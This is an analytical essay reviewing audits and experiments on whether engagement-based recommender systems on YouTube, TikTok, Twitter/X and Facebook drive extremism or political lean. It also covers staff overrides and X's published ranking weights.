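The same recommender reduces extreme viewing for moderates and greatly increases it for enthusiasts. If 99 out of 100 viewers are moderates, extreme videos make up about 1.6% of all viewing with or without the recommender. A study that looked only at this average would find no effect, even though the enthusiasts now watched little besides extreme videos.

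In the simulation by Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, the recommender did not amplify far-right videos even for users who started with them. My example and their simulation rest on different assumptions about how strongly the recommender responds to each choice, so only data from real enthusiasts can show which is more realistic.

### Experiments on recommendations

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) used automated accounts built from the viewing histories of 125 real people, most of whom watched a lot of far-right videos. For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three each followed a fixed rule, clicking either the top sidebar video, a random sidebar video or a random homepage video.

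For people with moderate tastes, the four accounts watched similar material. For heavy viewers of far-right videos, the accounts that followed recommendations watched clearly less partisan videos than the person had. The gap in partisanship between the person and the account that clicked the top video grew by about 0.003 for each far-right video among the first 60, so 30 such videos would widen it by 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation of the partisanship score.

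The recommendations also adapted quickly. When accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos, far-right suggestions almost disappeared from the sidebar within 30 to 40 videos, though a few remained on the homepage even after 90.

This is strong evidence that, on average, YouTube did not recommend more extreme videos to these viewers than they were already watching. It doesn't show that they would have watched less far-right material without recommendations, because the study had no condition without recommendations. The real viewers presumably found some of their videos through recommendations, and someone who always picks the most partisan one can end up watching extreme videos even when the average recommendation is mild.

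The finding also fits poorly with a simple version of the engagement explanation. If these people engage most with far-right videos, a system that predicted their behavior well should have kept recommending them. Perhaps the system's predictions relied too heavily on what is popular with everyone. Or YouTube may have applied a rule outside the score, since it said that changes it made in 2019 cut the watch time of "borderline" content and harmful misinformation by 50–70%. All of the bots' data come from after those changes. The viewing records from 2016 to 2019 mostly predate them and show no drift within sessions either, but they don't reveal what YouTube recommended.

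Liu and colleagues tested how more one-sided recommendations affect people. They built a copy of YouTube's interface and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more, each from a list of four suggestions. For a randomly chosen half of the participants, three of the four suggestions took the same side as the previous video, while for the rest the suggestions were evenly split.

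The one-sided lists changed what people watched. Liberals' choices became 6 percentage points more liberal, and conservatives' choices became 12 points more conservative. Random clicking would have produced a shift of about 12 points. Almost all the effects on opinions were too small to detect, and the largest was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The fourth experiment simulated a rabbit hole by showing some participants a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that became steadily more extreme, while others watched a series that stayed equally extreme. The increasingly extreme series changed opinions no more than the constant one. The sessions in these experiments were short, averaging about 23 minutes in the first three, so the results can't rule out gradual change over months or strong effects on a few vulnerable people.

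The prediction that feeds drift to extremes has therefore held up poorly on YouTube. It assumes both that YouTube maximizes engagement and that people engage most with videos somewhat more extreme than what they are used to. The viewing records give little reason to believe the second assumption, and the prediction's failure counts more against that assumption than against the first.

### Whether short video behaves differently

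TikTok users mostly watch whatever the app plays next, so their viewing history largely replaces the list of accounts they follow as the record of their tastes. Drift might be faster on such an app because it has much more data on each user's passing interests, and harder to measure because the list of followed accounts is a poor baseline.

For *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 automated accounts for up to 16 days. They assigned each account an interest in flat-earth theories, vaccines, climate change or US politics, and gave most accounts a side to take. A language model decided whether each video matched the account's interests. The account watched matching videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them, and skipped everything else after a second or two. Most accounts also watched, liked and bookmarked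 cooking videos, which the researchers included as a neutral comparison.

When the researchers trained accounts on both cooking and a polarizing topic, cooking took over the feed. They then trained 32 accounts only on the polarizing topics, though these accounts still watched any cooking videos that appeared. Over 15 days, the eight accounts for each topic received these totals:

| Topic | Videos on the topic |
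|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 |
| Vaccines | 126 |
| Flat earth | 735 |
| US politics | 5,117 |

Political videos soon made up most of the politics accounts' feeds, and their share stayed high and fairly stable. In the feeds of accounts for the other topics, cooking videos gradually took over.

The engagement objective doesn't explain this difference by itself. The accounts reacted to cooking and to their own topic in the same way, so a system that counted only their reactions would not have favored either. Other users' reactions or the supply of videos might explain it, but hashtags for vaccines and US politics were about equally popular. TikTok may also demote topics that attract misinformation. This would fit the finding that accounts opposed to vaccines received only about two videos each on the subject, although flat-earth accounts kept receiving videos that agreed with them.

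Political accounts that took one side received mostly videos from that side, and the balance did not change over time. Four accounts that watched both sides received mostly left-leaning videos, and the imbalance grew slightly. But the audit recorded only which side a video took, so it could not detect a shift from mild to extreme videos on the same side. The one-sided accounts also skipped every opposing video immediately, whereas a person might watch an infuriating one to the end.

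*Normalizing toxicity* reports much more alarming results from four accounts based on types of young user. Misogynistic content on their "For You" pages rose from 13% to 56% in five days. For two of the accounts, softer material then began to replace the most openly misogynistic videos. Results on short video seem to depend heavily on the topic and on how the accounts behave. Pecher and colleagues describe an audit of YouTube Shorts in which accounts that started with videos about the Taiwanese election soon received mostly entertainment. There is good evidence that short-video feeds adapt quickly, but not that they generally lead people to extremes.

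### Why the same goal can produce a mixed feed

As the example of Twitter's 2023 weights showed, ranking by engagement can fill a user's feed with opponents if the user often replies to them. But replies don't always come from disagreement. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues checked 900 comments on the three groups of controversial YouTube channels and found only five that criticized the video. A heavy weight on comments would therefore have favored like-minded videos for those viewers.

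The evidence on watch time is also mixed. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, one-sided suggestions increased viewing by 7.3 minutes in one group of moderates, who started with a liberal video, and reduced it by 4.9 minutes in another, who started with a conservative video. The researchers suspect that these "moderates" leaned somewhat left and disliked getting more conservative videos. A platform that maximized watch time would give one-sided suggestions to the first group and balanced ones to the second.

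Feeds can also show a mix of political views for reasons unrelated to arguments. Trending videos go to everyone, and a system has to show users unfamiliar material to learn what they like. In the audit by Haroon and colleagues, accounts that had watched only very-left videos were still shown homepages where 23% of the first eight videos leaned right or very right.

Maximizing engagement can produce either a narrow or a mixed feed, so finding one or the other is little evidence that "it maximizes engagement" is the right explanation. Researchers could test this explanation by showing people posts from both sides in random order, recording how often they like, reply to or finish watching each side's posts, and combining these rates with the platform's weights to predict whose feeds will be narrow. If people who mostly react to opponents had feeds as like-minded as everyone else's, the explanation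 would be wrong about filter bubbles, even if like-minded feeds were common. None of the Facebook, YouTube or TikTok studies above included this test.

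## Why audits found a political lean, and what was done outside the score

Maximizing engagement doesn't by itself imply a political lean, but it will produce one if posts from one side get more of the reactions that the scoring rule counts. A lean could also come from outside the score, for example if staff boost particular accounts. Most audits of Twitter and X have found a lean to the right. The largest audit used data from 2020, before Elon Musk, whom people often blame for the lean, bought the company in October 2022.

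### Twitter's experiment on its own users

When Twitter introduced ranking in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on a chronological feed. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, compared this control group, which included nearly two million daily users, with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked feed. Many of the researchers worked at Twitter. They counted a user as having seen a post if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. For any set of posts, such as those by one party's politicians, they then compared how many users in each group saw at least one of them on a given day:

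$$a = \left(\frac{R_{\text{ranked}}}{4R_{\text{chronological}}} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

Here $R$ is the number of users reached, and the 4 adjusts for the larger size of the ranked group. An amplification of 0% means the posts reached the same share of users in both groups, and 100% means the share was twice as large in the ranked group.

The researchers applied this measure to 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, using data from April to August 2020. In every country except Germany, ranking amplified the main right-wing party significantly more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In the UK it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. Excluding senior members of the government made little difference,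 and ranking did not consistently favor either governing or opposition parties.

However, when the researchers calculated amplification for each politician separately in the US, the UK and Canada, they found no significant link with party. Both results can be true. Suppose each party has two politicians, who each reach 100 people in the chronological feed and 200 in the ranked one, so everyone's amplification is 100%. In the chronological feed, nobody sees both politicians from the same party, so each party reaches 200 people. In the ranked feed, half of each left-wing politician's audience also sees the other, so their party reaches 300 people, while the right-wing politicians' audiences don't overlap, so their party reaches 400. Amplification is then 50% for the left-wing party and 100% for the right-wing party. The study therefore shows that ranking widened the combined audience of right-wing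 parties more, not that it boosted the typical right-wing politician more.

The study also found no support for the idea that ranking favors political extremes. Ranking generally amplified far-left and far-right parties, such as Die Linke and the AfD in Germany or Vox in Spain, less than moderate parties in the same country. The results for American news were less clear. Based on bias ratings from the company AllSides, ranking amplified partisan outlets more than centrist ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. Ratings from another company, Ad Fontes, also showed less amplification for neutral outlets, but amplification for the partisan left was relatively low, at 10.5%. The two companies disagree most about outlets on the left, so the size of the lean in news depends partly on who labels the outlets.

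Because control users still saw what people with ranked feeds reposted, the true effects of ranking may be larger than these figures.

Huszár and colleagues left the cause open. They suggested that parties may use Twitter differently, which would fit the engagement explanation if right-wing parties' posts drew more replies and reposts. The study measured only reach, but Twitter had the data to check this. Because control users saw posts in chronological order, the company could have measured their reactions per view to each party's posts with much less interference from the ranking. If those rates, combined with the weights, had been higher for the right in Canada but about equal for both sides in Germany, the objective would have explained the pattern well.

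### A small lean in the 2022 midterms

*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (Duskin, Schafer and colleagues, 2025) describes an outside audit run in November 2022, within weeks of Musk's purchase of Twitter. The researchers began with 20 automated accounts, each following one candidate in a close Senate race. Every day the accounts followed more people, chosen either from Twitter's suggestions or from users retweeted by accounts they already followed. Twice a day, the researchers collected the first 50 posts in both the ranked and the chronological feed for 18 of the accounts, 90,544 posts in total. They scored each post's author from −1 for those who mainly retweeted left-leaning influencers to 1 for those who mainly retweeted right-leaning ones.

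Ranking moved the average author 0.12 to the right. Whom an account followed mattered far more. The average author was 1.54 further right for accounts with right-leaning networks than for those with left-leaning ones. The accounts never liked, replied to or reposted anything, so the lean must have come from how Twitter's system used their follow lists, from other people's reactions, or from something outside the score.

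Other early audits found patterns that a uniform lean to the right doesn't explain. In the *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems*, ranking gave far-left participants 21.8% more posts from far-left accounts they followed. Its estimate for right-leaning accounts was −11.2%, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out an increase. These figures cover only accounts that people already followed, so recommended posts from other accounts could still lean right. *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media* (2021) reports that bots that started with left-leaning sources drifted towards the centre, while those that started with right-leaning sources stayed on the right. The bots' early friends strongly affected what they later saw and shared, so ranking may not have caused the difference.

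### Which accounts gained in February 2023

To explain the lean, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) reanalyzed the feeds that Milli and colleagues had recorded in February 2023. About three-quarters of the participants leaned left, so the researchers matched all 188 right-leaning participants with 188 left-leaning ones who were similar in age, education and other characteristics. They measured an account's visibility by how many of these 376 people had at least one of its posts in their feed, and judged its politics by who followed it.

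Right-leaning accounts were more visible in the ranked feeds than in the chronological ones, and left-leaning accounts were less visible, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent. In Democrats' ranked feeds, right-leaning accounts appeared about twice as often as one would expect from the accounts they followed.

Musk gained the most, appearing in 94 people's chronological feeds and 179 people's ranked feeds. The next biggest gains went to right-leaning commentators and accounts that posted entertaining clips. The satirical site The Onion lost the most, followed by news organizations such as the Associated Press and *The New York Times*.

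The researchers then ran a regression on 2,667 accounts to estimate how each characteristic of an account was associated with its change in visibility, holding the others constant. The last column of the table gives a judgement on whether a rule that rewards predicted engagement could have produced each result.

| Characteristic of the account | Visibility in the ranked feed | Could the scoring rule explain it? |
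|---|---|---|
| More posts that stir up conflict | Higher | Yes, if these posts draw replies |
| Musk replied to it or reposted it | Higher | Partly |
| Officially verified business or government body | Lower | Yes, if its posts draw few reactions |
| More links to other websites | Lower | Yes, since the rule didn't count clicks on links |
| More political posts | Lower | Only if calm political posts draw few reactions |
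| Pays for Twitter Blue | No clear difference | No difference to explain |
| Leans right | No clear difference | No difference to explain |
| Leans left | Lower | Not without another cause |

Outside links show why the definition of engagement matters. None of the ten actions that Twitter's heavy ranker predicted in 2023 was a click on an outside link. If someone opened a news story and read it but didn't come back to like the post, reading it added nothing to the post's score. The midterm audit by Duskin and colleagues found about 21 outside links per 100 posts in the chronological feeds and 4 in the ranked ones. The 2023 field experiment on X also found that ranking demoted news outlets. If the people who follow news organizations are mostly on the left, showing less news could contribute to a political lean without any rule about politics.

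News organizations also tend to post often, which gives them more space in a chronological baseline. The regression controlled for follower count but not for how often an account posted, so some of the losses may reflect the baseline more than the engagement objective.

### What the controls do and don't explain

In the regression, right-leaning accounts had no advantage over neutral ones ($p = 0.92$), so their overall gains seem to have come from other characteristics. On average, 30% of a right-leaning account's posts stirred up conflict, compared with 22% for left-leaning accounts and 12% for neutral ones. Musk had also replied to or reposted about 17% of the right-leaning accounts and 4% of the left-leaning ones.

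Left-leaning accounts still lost visibility compared with neutral ones after the researchers controlled for all the other factors in the table. The controls therefore explained the right's advantage over neutral accounts, but not all of the difference between right and left.

Controlling for a factor also does not show that it was politically neutral. The conflict-stirring posts fit the engagement explanation well, because the scoring rule weighted replies heavily whichever side they came from. Musk's attention fits it less clearly. An account he replied to might gain visibility because many people reacted to the conversation, and the scoring rule would have rewarded that for any celebrity. But if Twitter had boosted Musk's posts by hand, part of the benefit to the accounts he replied to would have come from the boost. The company's owner would then have given the right an advantage, and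 the regression would record it as an effect of Musk's attention.

Efstratiou and colleagues stress that their findings are not necessarily causal. Musk may have replied to accounts because the ranking had already made them prominent in his own feed, which would also produce the correlation. A language model classified which posts stirred up conflict, using only their text, and its labels agreed imperfectly with a researcher's on a sample of 200. The whole regression explained only about a quarter of the variation in visibility.

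### The reported boost to Musk's posts

There is good reason to suspect a boost in exactly this period. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, based on interviews and internal documents, says that Musk ordered major changes to the algorithm after his post about the Super Bowl did worse than one by President Biden. At 2:36 the next morning, Monday 13 February 2023, Musk's cousin James asked Twitter's engineers for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". About 80 engineers reportedly worked on the problem. Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy* (2023), citing Platformer, adds that Twitter later reduced the boost to a factor below 1,000 but did not remove it.

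Musk denied this, calling the article "bogus" and blaming a disgruntled employee (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*). He acknowledged a brief bug but said that his likes and views relative to his follower count over the previous six months disproved the claim. Even if he was right about the overall figures, a boost that lasted a few days or weeks might not stand out in six months of data.

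Milli and colleagues collected their data from 11 to 27 February, so most of it comes from after the reported change. They also noticed that Musk was amplified far more than any other account. Ranking by engagement could have produced some of this, because he was already the account that most participants followed. One way to investigate would be to compare his prominence in ranked feeds on the first two days, before the engineers' emergency, with his prominence afterwards. If it was about the same, the boost can't be the main explanation. But few participants may have recorded their feeds in those two days, and a Super Bowl weekend is an unusual time.

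The boost can't explain the lean in the 2020 data or during the 2022 midterms, because both came before it. At most, it added to an existing lean.

### The 2024 election

Three studies of X around the 2024 presidential election again found that the right did better, though they used different baselines and measured different things.

Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, set up 120 automated accounts and collected posts from their ranked feeds for six weeks. Thirty accounts followed nobody, and the rest followed left-leaning, right-leaning or politically balanced sets of news outlets and politicians. The accounts didn't react to posts. The researchers gave more weight to posts near the top of the feed, where people are more likely to see them.

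Among the 20 most prominent authors shown to accounts that followed nobody, right-leaning authors had 30.2% of the exposure and left-leaning authors had 12.9%. The gap was smaller among the top 100, at 31.4% and 20.8%, so the lean was strongest among the most prominent authors. The balanced accounts got a roughly even mix, so following a few outlets and both presidential candidates was apparently enough to remove most of the default lean.

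Partisan accounts received more posts from strangers on their own side and fewer from the other side than the balanced accounts did. For example, left-leaning accounts saw less of Musk. These results seem to conflict with the AI-agent audit by Morosini and colleagues. Right-leaning posts were 23.3% more common in the agents' ranked feeds than in their chronological ones, while left-leaning posts were 6.1% less common, though that drop was not statistically significant. Right-leaning posts increased about as much for left-leaning agents (22.3%) as for right-leaning ones (24.5%). Left-leaning posts fell by 17.0% for right-leaning agents and barely changed for left-leaning ones.

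The two audits may not conflict, because they used different baselines. Suppose X's ranking added the same amount of right-leaning content to every account's feed. Morosini and colleagues would detect the increase by comparing each account's ranked feed with its own chronological feed. Ye and colleagues compared partisan accounts with balanced ones, so the increase would cancel out. That comparison is suited to measuring personalization, and their accounts that followed nobody are a better guide to the default feed.

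Using the agents' chronological feeds as the baseline may also have understated the lean. Those feeds contained more than twice as many right-leaning posts (14.9%) as left-leaning ones (6.5%). The agents had chosen whom to follow from X's page of suggested accounts, so if that page leaned right, the baseline did too. But the mix of personas and the subjects of the posts also affected these figures. Donald Trump's supporters, for example, may have posted more in the weeks after his victory because they were celebrating.

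Morosini and colleagues think the similar increase for both groups of users looks like a general preference for right-leaning posts rather than personalization. The engagement objective could still produce it. Toxic posts were 80.3% more common in the ranked feeds of left-leaning agents, with no significant change for right-leaning ones. If many of these were hostile posts from the right, X may have shown them to left-leaning agents because such posts provoke people, and shown right-leaning posts to right-leaning agents because people on the right like them. The agents never wrote replies, but X also trains its models on data from millions of other users. The researchers could check this by counting how many of the additional right-leaning posts in left-leaning agents' feeds were toxic.

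Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared the public view, like and retweet counts of prominent political accounts from January to October 2024, rather than examining feeds. Using a statistical test for sudden changes, they found one on 13 July, the day Trump survived an assassination attempt and Musk endorsed him. After that date, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, compared with 57% for the other accounts.

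The evidence for a party-wide change was weaker. The researchers compared five popular accounts from each party (Iyer, 2024, *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X*). The Republican accounts already had more views before July, and their advantage then grew by about 952,000 views. But retweets did not differ significantly between the parties, and Musk's surge may have lifted accounts that shared his opinions. The timing also makes the cause hard to identify, since an attempted assassination and a surprising endorsement would attract attention to Musk and Republicans even if X changed nothing. Graham and Andrejevic acknowledge that outsiders can't be sure whether the company changed its ranking.

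### Heating and a failed demotion

TikTok has confirmed that its staff sometimes decide what people see. Forbes' *TikTok’s Secret ‘Heating’ Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) revealed a practice called "heating", in which employees push a video into For You feeds until it reaches a chosen number of views. According to Search Engine Land, Forbes relied on six current and former employees and on internal documents, including one in which heated videos were reported to account for around 1–2% of all daily views. Search Engine Journal reports that TikTok said it used heating to introduce celebrities and new creators to its users.

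The company also gave a much smaller figure. In eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isnt as algorithmically driven* (2023), a spokesperson says that promoted content makes up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds and that only a few people in the US can approve it there. The two figures are compatible if the first counts views and the second counts distinct videos, which would mean that a heated video gets 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one. If both count views, they contradict each other, unless heating was much rarer in the US or had declined since the document was written.

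Heating is a clear exception to the engagement explanation, because staff set a target number of views before anyone knows how viewers will react. Nothing in these reports suggests that TikTok used heating to help a political side. But a small share of views could matter a great deal if staff concentrated it on one subject. If political videos made up 5% of all views, heating equal to 1% of all views could supply a fifth of political views.

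A rule outside the score can also have large effects when it fails. In March 2022 The Verge reported on an internal Facebook document about a fault that had repeatedly prevented the system from demoting harmful posts since October 2021. Views of misinformation rose by as much as 30% before engineers fixed the fault in March. Facebook's owner, Meta, confirmed the fault but called the increases in its internal measures small and temporary.

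Nobody intended this change, unlike Facebook's emergency measures around the 2020 election. The fault removed demotions rather than adding a boost, so posts rose towards the positions that the rest of the ranking gave them. The engagement objective can help explain why misinformation spread once the demotions failed, but an outsider could not have used it to predict that they would fail. Someone who saw the surge might reasonably but wrongly have concluded that Facebook had changed its weights.

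### How an auditor could recognize an override

An override is a decision outside the score that moves a post up or down regardless of how people are likely to react to it. It should affect how many reactions a post gets per view. Suppose a post needs a final score of 0.12 to get into a user's feed. An ordinary post must score 0.12 on its predicted likes, replies and other reactions. If the company multiplies one account's scores by 4, that account's posts need to score only 0.03 before the multiplication. If the predictions are accurate, then among posts that barely make it into the feed, the boosted ones will get about a quarter as much weighted engagement per view as the others.

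The comparison has to focus on posts near the cutoff. A very popular account may have many posts that would easily have qualified without a boost, so its average engagement could look normal even if the boost is large. An auditor also needs to rule out prediction errors. If the model overestimates how often people react to an account, that account's posts will get too many views for their engagement even though nobody intervened. This error should shrink as the model learns from new data, whereas a fixed multiplier would persist.

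The figures from Graham and Andrejevic allow a crude version of this test. After 13 July, Musk's retweets rose by 238% and his views by 138%, so his retweets per view rose by about 42%. For the other accounts, retweets rose by 152% and views by 57%, so retweets per view rose by about 61%. Likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the others. Musk's additional views brought fewer additional reactions than theirs did, as a boost would produce. But his endorsement may also have attracted many curious people who didn't want to like or share his posts. The figures are also averages over all posts, not just those near the cutoff, so the result is only a hint.

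When no news event coincides with a rise in an account's visibility, timing can help distinguish a ranking boost from a change in public interest. A boost can raise visibility within hours, without any earlier rise in how often people react to the account's posts. A change in public interest should raise reactions per view before visibility rises, or at the same time. Auditors could look for that rise in reactions in the chronological feed, where a ranking boost has no direct effect.

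Another clue is who sees the additional posts. Personalized ranking should show an account mainly to people who are likely to react to it, while a simple multiplier also shows it more to people who have ignored it for months. Right-leaning posts gained similarly among left-leaning and right-leaning agents, which fits an override but could also come from personalized ranking. The agents used new accounts, about which X knew little, so its predictions may have relied mostly on what was popular with everyone. The same pattern among long-standing users with well-known tastes would be stronger evidence of an override.

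Published code may not show whether a platform favors a political party. Efstratiou and colleagues point out that the code Twitter released in March 2023 contained labels for whether an author was Musk, a Democrat or a Republican. They think the company probably used these labels for testing and monitoring. Staff could use such labels to check that a change doesn't harm one party, or to favor one.

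The most direct evidence would come from X's logs. If X recorded each post's score before and after applying the rules outside the scoring formula, a regulator could take a random sample and see which accounts' posts those rules had raised or lowered. A lean already present before X applied the rules would have to come from the predictions, the weights or the choice of candidate posts, while one that appeared only afterwards would be an effect of the rules, intended or not.

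## Whether "engagement" names one objective

An auditor who knows only that a feed maximizes engagement can't predict how it will order two posts, even after ruling out every override. Any set of positive weights rewards engagement, and different sets can order the same posts differently.

### The same three posts under different weights

The opening example compared a friend's photo, a news report and an attack on the other party. The viewer has a 20% chance of liking the photo and a 0.5% chance of replying to it, compared with a 4% chance of liking the attack and a 3% chance of replying to it. In this table, only the weight for replies changes, while the weights for likes and reposts stay at 0.5 and 1.

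| Reply weight | Photo's score | Attack's score | Which ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.5 (Twitter, 2023) | 0.178 | 0.445 | Attack |
| 5.0 (X, August 2026) | 0.135 | 0.190 | Attack |
| 2.8 | 0.124 | 0.124 | Tie |
| 1.0 | 0.115 | 0.070 | Photo |

With the weight that X published in 2026, the attack still comes first, but it scores 1.4 times as much as the photo instead of 2.5 times. If "engagement" means the number of actions, so that every action counts as 1, the photo comes first, with 0.215 expected actions to the attack's 0.090. Weights of 20 for a repost, 1 for a like and 0.1 for a reply would put even the news report first.

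One post outranks another under every set of positive weights only if the viewer is at least as likely to take each action on it as on the other, and more likely to take at least one. No pair among these three posts meets that condition, so knowing that a feed "maximizes engagement" doesn't let us predict which of any two will rank higher. I chose the numbers to make this point, though. If the posts that get the most replies also get the most likes, many different weights will produce nearly the same feed.

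### Facebook's angry reactions

Facebook has changed its weights several times while continuing to rank by engagement. When it introduced "meaningful social interactions" in 2018, people had been commenting, liking and resharing less. According to internal documents that *The Wall Street Journal* reported on in September 2021, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment thirty.

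Facebook gave emoji reactions extra weight even before the 2018 rule. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in *The Washington Post* in October 2021 that the company began counting each reaction, including the angry face, as five likes in 2017. By 2019 its data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Facebook reduced the weight of the angry reaction, then set it to zero in September 2020. After that, users saw less misinformation, graphic violence and disturbing content, and were as active as before.

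Facebook was still ranking by engagement after this change, so the new weight can explain the improvement in a way the general objective can't. The evidence comes from the company's own analysis, and Facebook made other changes in 2020, including cutting the weight of reshares. The angry reaction is also an unusually easy case, because the company can infer something from it about how the reader felt. A reply could be an insult, a question or a compliment, and a system that predicts only whether someone will reply treats them all alike.

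### What X disclosed in 2026

X published new code for its For You feed on 20 January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that Musk had promised to repeat the release every four weeks. According to X's description of the code, the predictions now come from a model based on Grok, the language model from Musk's company xAI.

The January release did not settle what X was rewarding. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* points out that the release shows that the system calculates a weighted sum, but not what happens inside the neural network. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun called the code "redacted" and said it didn't make auditing possible.

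X added its working weights on 13 August, along with code for filtering posts, according to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. The marketing agency Foreground Digital lists them in *X published the real rules of reach* (2026). These are the main ones:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copy the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote the post or send it in a private message | 5 |
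| Follow the author | 4 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Open a link in the post | 0.2 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Ask to see less of this | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 |

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code explains that X gives rare actions larger weights partly to make up for their rarity.

X cut the reply weight by 63% from its 2023 level but reduced the penalty for a likely mute by only about 21%. One percentage point of mute probability now cancels out almost 12 points of reply probability, up from 5.5. With the example's 0.4% chance of a mute, the attack now scores −0.045, compared with 0.149 under the 2023 weights. X squeezes negative scores into a narrow band just above zero, so the attack would rank below every post with a normal positive score. For viewers who might either argue with an author or mute them, the increase in the mute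 penalty relative to the reply weight could matter more than the cut to the reply weight alone.

X also gives friends a bonus. If the viewer and the author follow each other, X adds 15 to the reply weight for the author's original posts, raising it from 5 to 20. With this bonus, the friend's photo scores 0.210 and overtakes the attack, which scores 0.190 if there is no chance of a mute. X is still ranking by predicted engagement, but a likely reply now counts for more when the post is a friend's.

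In a TechCrunch interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said outsiders can run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. But an anonymous guide, *What's missing*, lists several omissions, including the numbers the live model learned in training, how X builds the record of a user's past actions, and some cutoffs for filtering posts. Outsiders can now see how much each predicted action is worth, but they can't reproduce the live predictions for a particular viewer.

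The release also doesn't show the weights from earlier years. X promised in 2023 to keep its published code up to date but didn't, according to Social Media Today. Studies using 2024 data therefore have to assume that the 2023 weights, or something close to them, still applied.

### Posts that clash with users' values

One such study suggests that weighting replies heavily can lead a feed away from what its users care about. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users described earlier, used feeds from September and October 2024 and questions about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and hedonism. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values that each post expressed. The researchers then estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to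 appear in the ranked feed.

The ranking favored posts that expressed respect for rules, concern for society's security, and tradition. It disfavored posts about caring, dependability and protecting nature. To see whose values these were, the researchers compared the order in which people ranked the 19 values with the order in which posts or actions favored them. A correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

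| Compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Values that the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts that users liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts that users reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts that users replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed, liked and reposted largely in line with their values. Replies were the exception, especially among Democrats. Replies made up only 6.8% of recorded interactions, but the 2023 formula weighted them heavily. Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, and X learns this and shows them more of those posts.

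Users in this sample mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, so Stanford HAI's summary goes too far when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The evidence for the feedback loop also comes from very few replies. The study recorded 961 interactions by 149 people, and if the 6.8% refers to these, both parties combined wrote about 65 replies. The researchers acknowledge that a larger study would need to test the mechanism causally.

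The partisan difference could have another cause. The study appears to compare everyone's values with a single list of the values that X amplified across the whole sample. This comparison can show that X favored values that Democrats rank low, but not that each Democrat's own replies shaped their feed. If X showed more right-leaning posts to everyone, as the AI-agent audit of the 2024 election suggested, the feed would match Democrats' values less well even if they never replied to anything. Posts with more total likes, reposts and replies also expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so a system that relied on general popularity might produce the same pattern.

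A preregistered replication again found a negative correlation between Democrats' values and those that X amplified (−0.20), but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04). The evidence is therefore stronger for a difference between the parties than for a general conflict between X's ranking and users' values.

### What X's former head of product said

X did not reply to questions about the study, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). But Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded in a post, confirming that the system had once favored replies. He wrote that "the largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor" and added that X had known that angry replies led people to see more such posts. The month before, X had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which he said reduced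 ragebait by an order of magnitude.

Bier's statement, quoted by 404 Media, supports the idea that replies can make a feed angrier, and he had access to X's internal data. But his description of the fix doesn't match the published code, which adds 15 to a weight of 5, making it four times as large. For everyone else's posts, the reply weight is still ten times the like weight. Bier also doesn't define ragebait or give any data in the statement.

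If the figure is right, changing the weight on one action for one group of authors removed about 90% of ragebait, which would be strong evidence that the weights matter. The bonus can push strangers' hostile posts down the feed only by moving friends' posts above them, so it should do almost nothing for people with few mutual follows. X could check this by comparing how much ragebait these users and others saw before and after the change.

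### Replies as a sign of thoughtful engagement

Li and Gao recommend giving replies more influence, but by a different method than simply raising their weight. They treat likes and reposts as quick reactions, because each takes one click, and replies and quotes as thoughtful responses, because people have to write something. In their data, posts linking to unreliable websites attracted relatively more quick reactions. Among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on low-credibility posts, compared with 46.4% on high-credibility ones. When all types of engagement are treated as interchangeable, likes and reposts can make up for the missing replies.

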